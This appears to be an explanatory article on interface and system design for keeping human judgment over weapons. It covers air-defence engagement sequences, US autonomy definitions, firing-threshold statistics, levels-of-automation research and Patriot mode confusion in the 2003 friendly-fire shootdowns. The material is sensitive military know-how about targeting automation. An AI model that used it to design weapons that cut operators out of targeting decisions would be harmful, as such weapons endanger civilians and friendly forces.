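# Interface and system design for preserving operator judgment over weapons

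## How an engagement runs and what operator judgment requires

A weapon interface is the displays, controls and software a person uses to monitor, direct and stop a weapon. Its design belongs to human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Interface design matters more as software takes over jobs that gunners and pilots once did, such as finding objects, telling friend from enemy and steering missiles. Most weapons with such software still have an operator, the person who operates the weapon or its platform. The commander, who authorizes the weapon's use, may be elsewhere. Operator judgment means a decision to engage, hold or stop that is made with adequate information, enough time and a working means of carrying it out.

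How much room the operator has for such a decision depends on the engagement. An engagement starts with detecting an object, continues through identifying, selecting and firing at it, and ends with impact or abort. This sequence runs quite differently at a radar console than on a drone operator's tablet.

### An engagement at an air-defence console

Consoles differ, so the example here is a composite. A missile battery is guarding an airfield. Its radar receives a series of echoes, and software joins them into a track, which represents a single object with a position, height, speed and heading. The operator sees a new symbol on a map. No engagement has begun yet, so she can still prevent one.

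The software then classifies the track. It sends an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a coded radio signal that a cooperating friendly aircraft answers), checks the track against civil air corridors, and compares its speed and descent with stored profiles. It then attaches a label such as friend, hostile or unknown, and the symbol on the screen changes shape or colour. The operator can open the track's data, call the aircraft by radio, ask a neighbouring unit what information it has on the track, and change the label. She depends heavily on the machine at this stage because the object is far out of sight.

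Next the computer works out which tracks threaten the airfield, ranks them by time to impact and assigns a launcher. The operator sees the ranked list, often with a countdown, and can reorder it or hold fire. A setting called the engagement mode determines which steps the machine takes by itself and which wait for the operator. In one mode the launcher waits for her to press a button, and in another it fires when the countdown ends unless she has ordered it to hold. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had both kinds of mode.

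After launch, the operator watches the symbols for the interceptor and the target converge on her display. Some systems let her destroy the interceptor in flight, while others give her no way to intervene. Even where she can destroy it, the flight may last only seconds. If the target survives, the sequence starts again with less time.

### An engagement by a camera-guided munition

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. A soldier launches it from a tube, and an autopilot flies it to the search area. The operator sees a map and video from the nose camera, and can turn the drone round or crash it into empty ground. Over the search area, she steers the camera. The video shows a narrow view and is slightly delayed, and software may draw boxes round vehicles. When she puts the cursor on a truck and confirms, the weapon locks on,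 which means its own sensor tracks the truck and can guide the weapon to it. She can still choose another truck or decide not to choose any.

During the dive, the software keeps the truck in the centre of the frame, and the operator sees it in more detail than at any earlier point, perhaps including a red cross on the roof. If the drone accepts a wave-off, a command to break off the attack in flight, she can still send one, but only while the radio link holds, and links tend to fail near the ground, where terrain blocks them. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, though operators flew them until the final dive, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security. The article also describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack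 on Russian airfields, in which operators selected the targets on their screens and the quadcopters could keep adjusting their flight path after the signal dropped.

The operator at the console decides from symbols and usually cannot intervene after launch. With the munition, most of the decision is still open after launch, but she gets her best view in the last seconds, just before she loses the ability to stop the weapon.

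### Three classes of weapon

US policy sorts weapons by who picks the target. The definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. Under the 2023 text:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
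- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

A semi-autonomous weapon can do more on its own than the name suggests. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator controls which targets are selected. The classification therefore requires a person to pick the target but doesn't specify how well that person must be able to see it.

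The hardware alone doesn't determine a weapon's class either. The battery at the airfield is semi-autonomous when someone must press a button to launch, and operator-supervised when it is set to fire unless stopped. The directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for approval. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. An operator who fires the same missile into a crowded strait to hit whatever it finds first has not selected the target.

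Real products are just as hard to classify. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises and can intervene. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, so Just Security concludes that users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Turkish Kargu-2 is hard to classify because its use in Libya is disputed. Some analysts think it attacked convoys and retreating fighters there with no data link to an operator, which would make it autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects that reading and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

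The article's hardest case involves no new hardware. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Just Security calls it uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. The directive's wording helps, though, because it excludes "a particular model of tank" from the meaning of a specific target group. If the drones have kept track of the original vehicles, they are still pursuing what the operator selected, but if they can only recognize tanks of that model within a set area, they are attacking a type, and the machine is selecting the targets.

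### Four conditions for judgment

The directive also requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. American diplomats had justified the vagueness in 2016 by saying that the right level changes with the setting in which the weapon operates. That is a fair reason not to set a single level, but it leaves engineers without a standard to design to. A more useful approach is to ask what an operator must have before her decision counts as a judgment.

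The operator needs information about the object and its surroundings, an understanding of what that information means and how the machine produced it, time to think, and a means of acting on her conclusion. Much of this is familiar from research on automation. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three properties that an interface should give an operator: observability (she can monitor the system's status), predictability (she understands how it behaves) and directability (she can influence it). These roughly correspond to information, understanding and a means of acting. The list omits time, which is often the scarcest of the four in air defence.

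Suppose an operator at the airfield console can fire on a track labelled hostile 40 kilometres away. If the screen leaves out the track's height, the IFF result and the air corridors, she can choose whether to fire but has no evidence to weigh in making that choice.

Now suppose she has all the data but no training in how the software classifies tracks. She sees that the object is fast and descending, and she treats the hostile label as separate evidence, although the software derived the label from the speed and descent. She has counted the same evidence twice, and showing her more data would not correct the error.

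Time is a matter of arithmetic. Say the object is a missile flying at 800 metres a second, and the battery must hit it at least 10 kilometres out. The missile reaches that line in 37.5 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second needs 10 of them to get there, and the radar and software have spent another 10 forming and classifying the track. The operator has about 17 seconds. For an airliner at 250 metres a second the same sum gives her 100. (The figures are invented, but the structure of the sum is general.)

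Finally, an operator may have the data, training and time to conclude correctly that a track is an airliner, and still be unable to stop the launch. If the console is in the mode that fires unless stopped, and her hold order takes four seconds to reach the launcher, an order given with three seconds left on the countdown arrives too late.

The best-known real case is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas blames a badly designed display, which gave the controllers the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. The US Navy's investigation put more weight on stress and fixation among the crew, and found that Aegis had worked as designed. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a system can record the right height, as designed,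 and still present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

That crew lacked what researchers call situation awareness. In the standard account, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At the console, an operator perceives a track at a certain height and speed, comprehends that it is in a civil corridor and climbing like an airliner, and projects that it will pass overhead and carry on. An error at the first level spoils the other two. Situation awareness also lets an operator notice when the automation is performing badly or faces a situation beyond its limits.

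### Presence and responsibility

Diplomats and journalists often speak of a human "in the loop", which means that a person is part of the decision sequence but does not specify what she can do there. An operator who spends no more than two seconds on each target, sees only a label and approves everything the machine proposes is still in the loop. People supervising a machine also cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens. One expert told Puscas that in command centres it is hard to get back into the cognitive loop when something suddenly happens, "no matter how good the interface is". The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to be aware of critical information when she has to take over. Levels of automation, which rank how much of a task the machine does, do not measure the operator's ability to judge targets, her alertness or her awareness of critical information.

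Legal responsibility is another separate matter. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Australian military doctrine to argue for putting command rather than control at the centre of the debate. The doctrine divides command into what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and what a commander does (decides and leads). A person can have all three of the former in a given engagement without having decided or led, so naming the console operator as the accountable person does not give her the time she lacked to decide.

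Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the operator matters less than the public thinks, because people exercise judgment over a weapon throughout its life, starting with the engineers who choose the training data and the commanders who limit its area, targets and hours. It adds that operators may have the least control of all, and that a commander's limits can do more than a last-minute intervention. Much of the control does lie with engineers and commanders, but they decide in advance, based on assumptions about what the weapon will encounter. If an ambulance drives into the permitted area, only someone watching at the time can respond, and that person needs all four conditions.

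### The two errors and the firing threshold

An operator can err by firing on the wrong object or by failing to fire on a real threat. The directive's term "unintended engagement" covers only the first error. The directive also accounts for the second, since it states that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of radar research, shows how the two errors are connected.

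Imagine boiling down all the evidence about a track into one score. Harmless objects score 0 on average and threats score $d'$ on average, with the same bell-shaped spread of 1 around each. The number $d'$ measures how well the evidence separates the two groups. The operator fires when the score exceeds a threshold $c$. She then fires on a share $1-\Phi(c)$ of harmless objects and misses a share $\Phi(c-d')$ of threats, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Some values:

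| Separation $d'$ | Threshold $c$ | Harmless objects fired on | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.13% | 50% |

With the evidence fixed at $d'=2$, a stricter threshold cuts wrongful firing from 16 to 2.3 percent but raises missed threats from 16 to 50 percent. Moving the threshold lowers one error only by raising the other. Better evidence can lower both. At $d'=3$ and a threshold of 1.5, both errors fall below 7 percent.

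Where to put the threshold depends on the odds and the stakes. The rule that minimizes expected cost is to fire when the evidence favours "threat" over "harmless" by more than

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{threat})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a wrongful shot}}{\text{cost of a missed threat}}.$$

In the model, this puts the threshold at $c = d'/2 + \ln(\beta)/d'$. If threats and harmless objects are equally common and $d'$ is 2, a threshold of 2 is right for someone who considers a wrongful shot about seven times as bad as a missed threat. That weighting is a value judgment and belongs in the rules of engagement, whoever fires the weapon.

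When threats are rare, most of a battery's shots can be mistakes even if its error rate on harmless tracks is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are threats. At $d'=2$ and a threshold of 2, the battery engages five of the threats and about 23 harmless objects. At $d'=3$ and a threshold of 3, it still engages five threats but only about one harmless object.

The model is a simplification, because evidence does not arrive as a single score and an enemy will try to make threats look harmless. Better evidence also takes time to collect. A ten-second radio call uses more than half of the 17 seconds the operator has if the track is the missile, and a tenth of the 100 she has if it is the airliner. Because the radar measures speed, the console can show her which time limit applies, but the longer limit shrinks if an aircraft can release a missile from far away.

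## Dividing the engagement between operator and machine

An operator with 17 seconds cannot carry out the whole engagement herself, so designers have to decide which parts she does and which the software does. They have mostly described this division with levels of automation. Three scales recur in writing about weapons, and each ranks something different.

### What the scales measure

The oldest scale had nothing to do with weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of controlling remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels, paraphrased, are:

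| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
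| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The steps from level 1 to level 10 differ in kind. Levels 1 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the computer reports after it has acted. For a weapon, the step from 5 to 6 matters more than all the later ones together, because at level 6 the missile launches if the operator is distracted, while at level 5 it does not.

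Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single number with a separate level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and manual at the next.

The third scale applies only to weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs a group of academics campaigning for robot arms control, adapted it from research on supervising machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini give a lightly modified version in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. At level 1, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects the target and a human must approve it. At level 4, the program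 selects and attacks under a supervisor who can abort, and at level 5 it does so with no further human involvement. The scale ranks systems by who picks the target and who can stop the attack, but it does not cover where the information about the target came from.

### One engagement, scored by stage

The missile battery at the airfield could have either of two hypothetical consoles. With both, the launcher fires only after the operator presses a button, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and level 3 on Sharkey's.

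| Stage | Console A | Console B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar and software form the track and send the IFF query (high automation) | The same (high) |
| Analysing it | The screen shows height, speed, IFF result and air corridors, and the operator labels the track (low) | Software labels the track and puts the data two menus down (high) |
| Selecting a decision | Software recommends firing on tracks she has labelled hostile, and she approves or refuses (medium) | Software recommends firing on tracks it has labelled hostile, and she approves or refuses (medium) |
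| Implementing the action | The computer assigns the launcher and guides the interceptor (high) | The same (high) |

Suppose an airliner with a broken transponder, the device that answers radio queries, descends towards the airfield. At console A, the operator has the air corridor in front of her and must work out what the object is. At console B, she sees the object labelled hostile and a button, and decides only whether to accept the software's conclusion. The single-number scales give both consoles the same score.

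A third console, C, leaves the labelling to the operator, as A does, but then fires on whatever she has labelled hostile unless she vetoes the launch within ten seconds. C is less automated than B in analysis but more automated in decision selection. The scales cannot show which is more automated overall, because their levels are ranks, and ranks from different stages cannot be added or averaged. Yet C may well protect the airliner better than B, since it fires only on tracks that the operator has labelled hostile herself. A rule that simply required her approval before every launch would permit B and forbid C.

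Some weapons are highly automated at every stage. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles at the last moment. According to Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, a person has to activate them, after which they search for, track and engage anything that fits a profile of speed and angle of approach. The operators set the limits of that profile in advance. The guns will also destroy a friendly aircraft that fits it. The crew supervises in real time, but it makes most of its judgments about targets beforehand, when it sets those few numerical limits.

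### The case for leaving the choice to people

A common proposal is to let machines gather and combine information while people choose what to do about it. Computers are better at turning radar echoes into tracks, but more computing power does not determine how many missed threats are acceptable to avoid one wrongful shot. Operators who have been choosing actions all along are also more likely to understand the situation well enough to take over when the software fails than those who have only watched it choose.

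*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested this division with a simulated weapon, comparing partial automation with fully manual and fully automatic control. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error was lower under both kinds of automation than under manual control, and pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The experimenters concluded from performance alone, not ethics or law, that pilots should keep control of the final release.

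Leaving the final release to the operator does little to preserve their judgment if they merely accept what the computer proposes. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, rejects level 3 of his classification for this reason. He cites an experiment by the engineer Missy Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Sharkey calls level 1 ideal and accepts level 2 if the operator has time to deliberate, though he warns that people given a ranked list of targets tend to take the top one.

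That warning exposes a weakness in the proposal. A designer who keeps decision selection manual but automates everything before it can still leave the operator without a meaningful choice. A ranked list is information, but it is also very nearly a recommendation. Similarly, the hostile label on console B belongs to the analysis stage, but once it appears on the screen, the operator has little left to decide.

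Showing the operator everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed the details of every missile and mission with light filtering. The other presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. In preliminary trials, military personnel found the detailed display too much work and thought the graphical one left out information they needed to fully understand the matching problem.

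### What happens when the automation fails

The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Three of the analysts later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). More automation could mean a higher level within a stage or automation of a later stage. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the analysts ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation, ranked the results wherever the differences were statistically significant, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

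| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant. The effect looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, with a correlation of +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This is the main statistical support for keeping people in charge of decision selection.

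The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging from the table in the meta-analysis, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. Rank correlations also show how consistently performance fell, but not how far.

The experiments also defined failure in a way that fits weapons poorly. "Breakdown" meant that the automation stopped and people had to resume the task by hand. The equivalent at an air-defence console would be losing the software that labels tracks, which the operator would notice at once. The failure that kills friendly pilots is a wrong label from software that otherwise seems to be working. The meta-analysis counted cases of people following wrong advice as lapses in situation awareness. Situation awareness fell with automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

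Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's 2007 targeting experiment, one of the six, is closer to the weapon case. People made engagement decisions in a command-and-control simulation with aids that were sometimes wrong. When the aid was right, more automation went with better performance (+0.84). When a mostly reliable aid was wrong, accuracy suffered more if the aid recommended decisions than if it only organized information. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar problem among professional air traffic controllers. Controllers spotted conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect.

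### Nuclear crews and the missing trade-off

In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked at the four with other participants and found little sign of a trade-off. More automation improved airline pilots' routine performance. It made no difference to anything measured in air traffic controllers, and an experiment on controlling several drones also found no effect. Military personnel did worse at a drone-routing task with more automation, even while the automation was working.

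Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with four degrees of automation from manual upwards. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, although the lumberjack model implies that it should fall. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

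Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else. The failure was in a plant valve, not in the automation, which was a computerized system that helped crews carry out procedures. They argued that the awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, when it would have been better to test whether they knew the current values. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did fit the model. Even so, Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis included few professionals, and they left open whether the effect carries over to complex work.

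The objection about the valve matters most for weapons because it distinguishes two situations an air-defence crew can face. In the first, the software works but something unexpected happens outside it, such as a raid from a new direction. The nuclear result suggests that more automation needn't hurt in this situation and might help. In the second, the software's picture of the sky is wrong. The nuclear crews never faced an equivalent failure, so their results give no reason to worry less about console B.

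### Whether levels help designers

Besides correcting the statistics, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers have refined levels of automation for about 65 years without getting reliable predictions, and that the concept itself may be at fault. They point to practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. Several airlines first wrote policies that treated automation as a strict hierarchy, then found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that fit no hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

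In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had made a related argument against using levels in design, saying that they direct attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The consoles above support this, since the number 5 describes what the computer waits for but not what the operator knows when she presses the button.

Defenders of the scales have two main replies. David Kaber, whose position paper started the exchange with Jamieson and Skraaning, admits that predictions from levels have been imprecise. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he still considers levels useful and the best thing researchers have to offer designers, and that he wants finer-grained versions. They question how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying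 parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Johnson (2025) still presents the trade-off as clearly established, based on the 2014 meta-analysis.

Levels can also be used to write rules, where their failure to predict performance matters less. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose an international agreement under which Sharkey's levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could negotiate exceptions that allow level 3 for planned attacks on known military objectives and level 4 for systems, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, that defend places or vehicles with people in them. Level 5 would not be allowed. Sharkey rejects levels 3 and 4 outright, so two parties can agree on the scale and still disagree about which weapons are acceptable.

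Sharkey's verdicts on the levels also depend on conditions that the levels' definitions don't include. He says that at level 1 the operator has full awareness of the target area and enough time to deliberate, but the definition of level 1 requires neither. A gunner who picks his own target through smoke in two seconds is at level 1. A rule or specification that uses levels therefore has to state the information and time separately, and it is better to assign a level to each stage of the engagement than one to the whole weapon.

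### Moving the line during an engagement

All this assumes that designers fix the division of tasks once. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency and safety to this practice. Operators may be idle for hours and then have too much to do, so a division that suits a quiet period will not suit a raid. The division can instead be changed during operation, either by the machine (adaptive automation) or by the operator (adaptable automation).

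An adaptive system needs a trigger for switching automation on or off, and Cummings and colleagues describe several. A clock can switch automation off for part of every hour to keep people alert. An event can switch it on, for example when drones under one operator's control move from cruising to a bombing run, but designers have to foresee the event, and some operators could have managed without help. A model of the operator can predict when she will be overloaded. Designers can also try to detect overload with sensors on her body, but the readings are noisy and vary a great deal from person to person, and Cummings and colleagues judged the technology unfit for operational use when they wrote. They do cite laboratory experiments in which adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness and lowered workload.

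The obvious adaptive rule, raising automation as workload rises, is dangerous on a weapon. The machine would take over decision selection when there are many tracks and friendly aircraft are most likely to be among them. The operator may also not notice the change. It would be safer to let the machine adapt only how it gathers and sorts information, and to keep the rule for launching fixed.

Adaptable automation avoids the unannounced change but gives the operator another task, and she is most likely to need a different setting when she has least time to choose one. It has not been shown to remove the trade-off between performance in normal running and coping with failure. In a simulated process-control task, it gave better results in normal running than a fixed intermediate level, but people controlling the process by hand still coped better when the automation failed.

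Task-based delegation makes adaptable control less laborious. Instead of setting a level of automation, the operator gives the machine a task with a goal and some limits, much as she would brief a colleague. For example, she might tell it to watch the north road with two drones until two o'clock, stay west of the river, and report any vehicles. Software works out the routes and timing. She can also specify details such as the altitude and leave the rest open, so the division of work depends on what she chooses to specify. With weapons, the wording of the available tasks can determine who selects the targets. "Find tanks on this road and show them to me" leaves target selection with her, while "Clear this road of tanks" hands it to the machine. Under the Pentagon's definitions, drones carrying out the second task would be operating as an autonomous weapon.

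*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) shows how such delegation might look in practice, with a cockpit display design for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, planning software gathers information and proposes plans, and the drones carry out the plan she picks. In the paper's example, a missile battery appears beside an airfield that the drones are about to attack. The display marks the current plan in red and shows two alternatives next to it, with the drones' assignments on a map. The pilot can choose one or adapt it, and open more detail if she has time.

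In terms of the four stages, this leaves decision selection with the pilot, but the analysis already includes part of the decision. The display gives each plan one expected success rate, which combines how well the plan meets the objectives with how much risk it carries. In the example, objectives are at 60 percent, risk at 80 and overall success at 40, the figure that equal weighting of the objectives and the absence of risk would give. The designers say they want to leave the pilot the sort of question that asks how many drones a target is worth, but a pilot who relies on the overall rate has accepted someone else's answer, although both components are visible directly below it. Fighter pilots helped develop the display, but the designers had not yet evaluated it with them at the time of publication.

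## Engagement modes and mode confusion in air and missile defence

An operator who can change how work is divided between her and the machine also has to know which division is in force. In air defence, she usually changes it by switching modes. A mode is any setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input, and the engagement mode at the airfield console is one example.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the term mode error for taking an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods extended the idea to automation that acts by itself. The airline pilots they studied could lose track of what the automation was doing without having pressed anything. Mode confusion therefore means acting, or not acting, because of a false belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do.

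Suppose a battery shoots down an airliner. If the operator mistook it for a missile and fired, she misidentified the target. If she had doubts but let the software fire because it had always been right before, she trusted it too much. If she recognized the airliner but did nothing because she believed the system needed her approval to fire, when it was about to fire automatically, she was confused about the mode. A clearer mode display would help only with the last of these errors.

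### How Patriot and Aegis assign the firing step

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has one setting for who labels a track and another for who fires. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) match these settings with those of Aegis, the Navy's shipboard equivalent. Aegis crews use rules they set in advance, called "doctrines".

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
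|---|---|---|
| A person labels the track | Manual identification mode | Manual identification |
| Software labels the track | Automatic identification mode | Separate doctrines for sending IFF queries, labelling tracks and removing false ones |
| A person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

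Patriot's two settings are independent, so a crew can let the software label every track and still fire by hand. "Semi-automatic" therefore describes only the launch, not whether a person or the software decided that the track was hostile. The Aegis names are more misleading, because a person has to fire in Auto SM (Standard Missile) mode despite the word "auto".

Patriot's automatic mode is also crude. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls it mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. An engineer at Patriot's contractor told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where tracks are harder to tell apart.

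When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for the semi-automatic mode, and its apparent success made the Army comfortable with it. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. The success was disputed. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts that President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 hits on 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation credited Patriot with at most four out of 47.

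The best public description of the Patriot console is *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT student project based on an Army manual and press reports. It shows a round map display, with separate areas of the panel for console mode, engagement and launcher control. The engage button and an override are in front of the operator. Friendly tracks are green, unknown ones amber and hostile ones red, while missile status appears in monochrome below the map. Another panel shows the alert state and the current weapon control orders. Because the colours describe only the tracks, an operator has to combine information from several of these places to know what the battery will do next.

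Bertuccelli also gives rough timings. Detection takes about 20 seconds, the operators' checks take 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20. Removing the operators would cut 10 to 60 seconds from a sequence that lasts 50 to 100. That saving matters a great deal in a salvo, but less against a single short-range missile such as the Iraqi Al Samoud, which flew for three or four minutes.

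### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the aircraft. The software compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

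The system sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not necessarily display. The battery could not try a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, because it had not loaded the codes. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

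The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was working alone. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The Ministry of Defence does not state the engagement mode, but it says the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in that mode. Bertuccelli, writing at the time, reported a belief that the batteries had been in automatic. Semi-automatic seems more likely for the Tornado, because the ministry had the board's findings and the witness statements. If so, the crew knew they were firing but were wrong about the target, and mode confusion played no part in the Tornado's loss.

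### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before anything could fire, and Hawley reports that this let the batteries stay in automatic mode without shooting. It also gave the crews two settings to keep in mind at once:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | A missile fires when an operator orders it |
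| Automatic | Nothing fires | A missile fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, the two modes produce the same result, so no one can tell from the battery's behaviour which mode it is in. The difference appears when the launchers become ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from the Karbala area in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Its PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached, found no missile and homed in on one of the F/A-18s, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

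US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that a missile was aimed at it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles.

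In both accounts, crews believed in a missile that did not exist, and an order from the command centre led to the launch. The accounts differ over whether the order was meant to cause a launch. If Central Command's version is complete, the director wanted to fire, and the error was again misidentification. If Hawley is right, it was a mode error that began with a misidentification. An official summary might well have recorded "bring your launchers to ready" as an order to launch because it led to one, but that is a guess.

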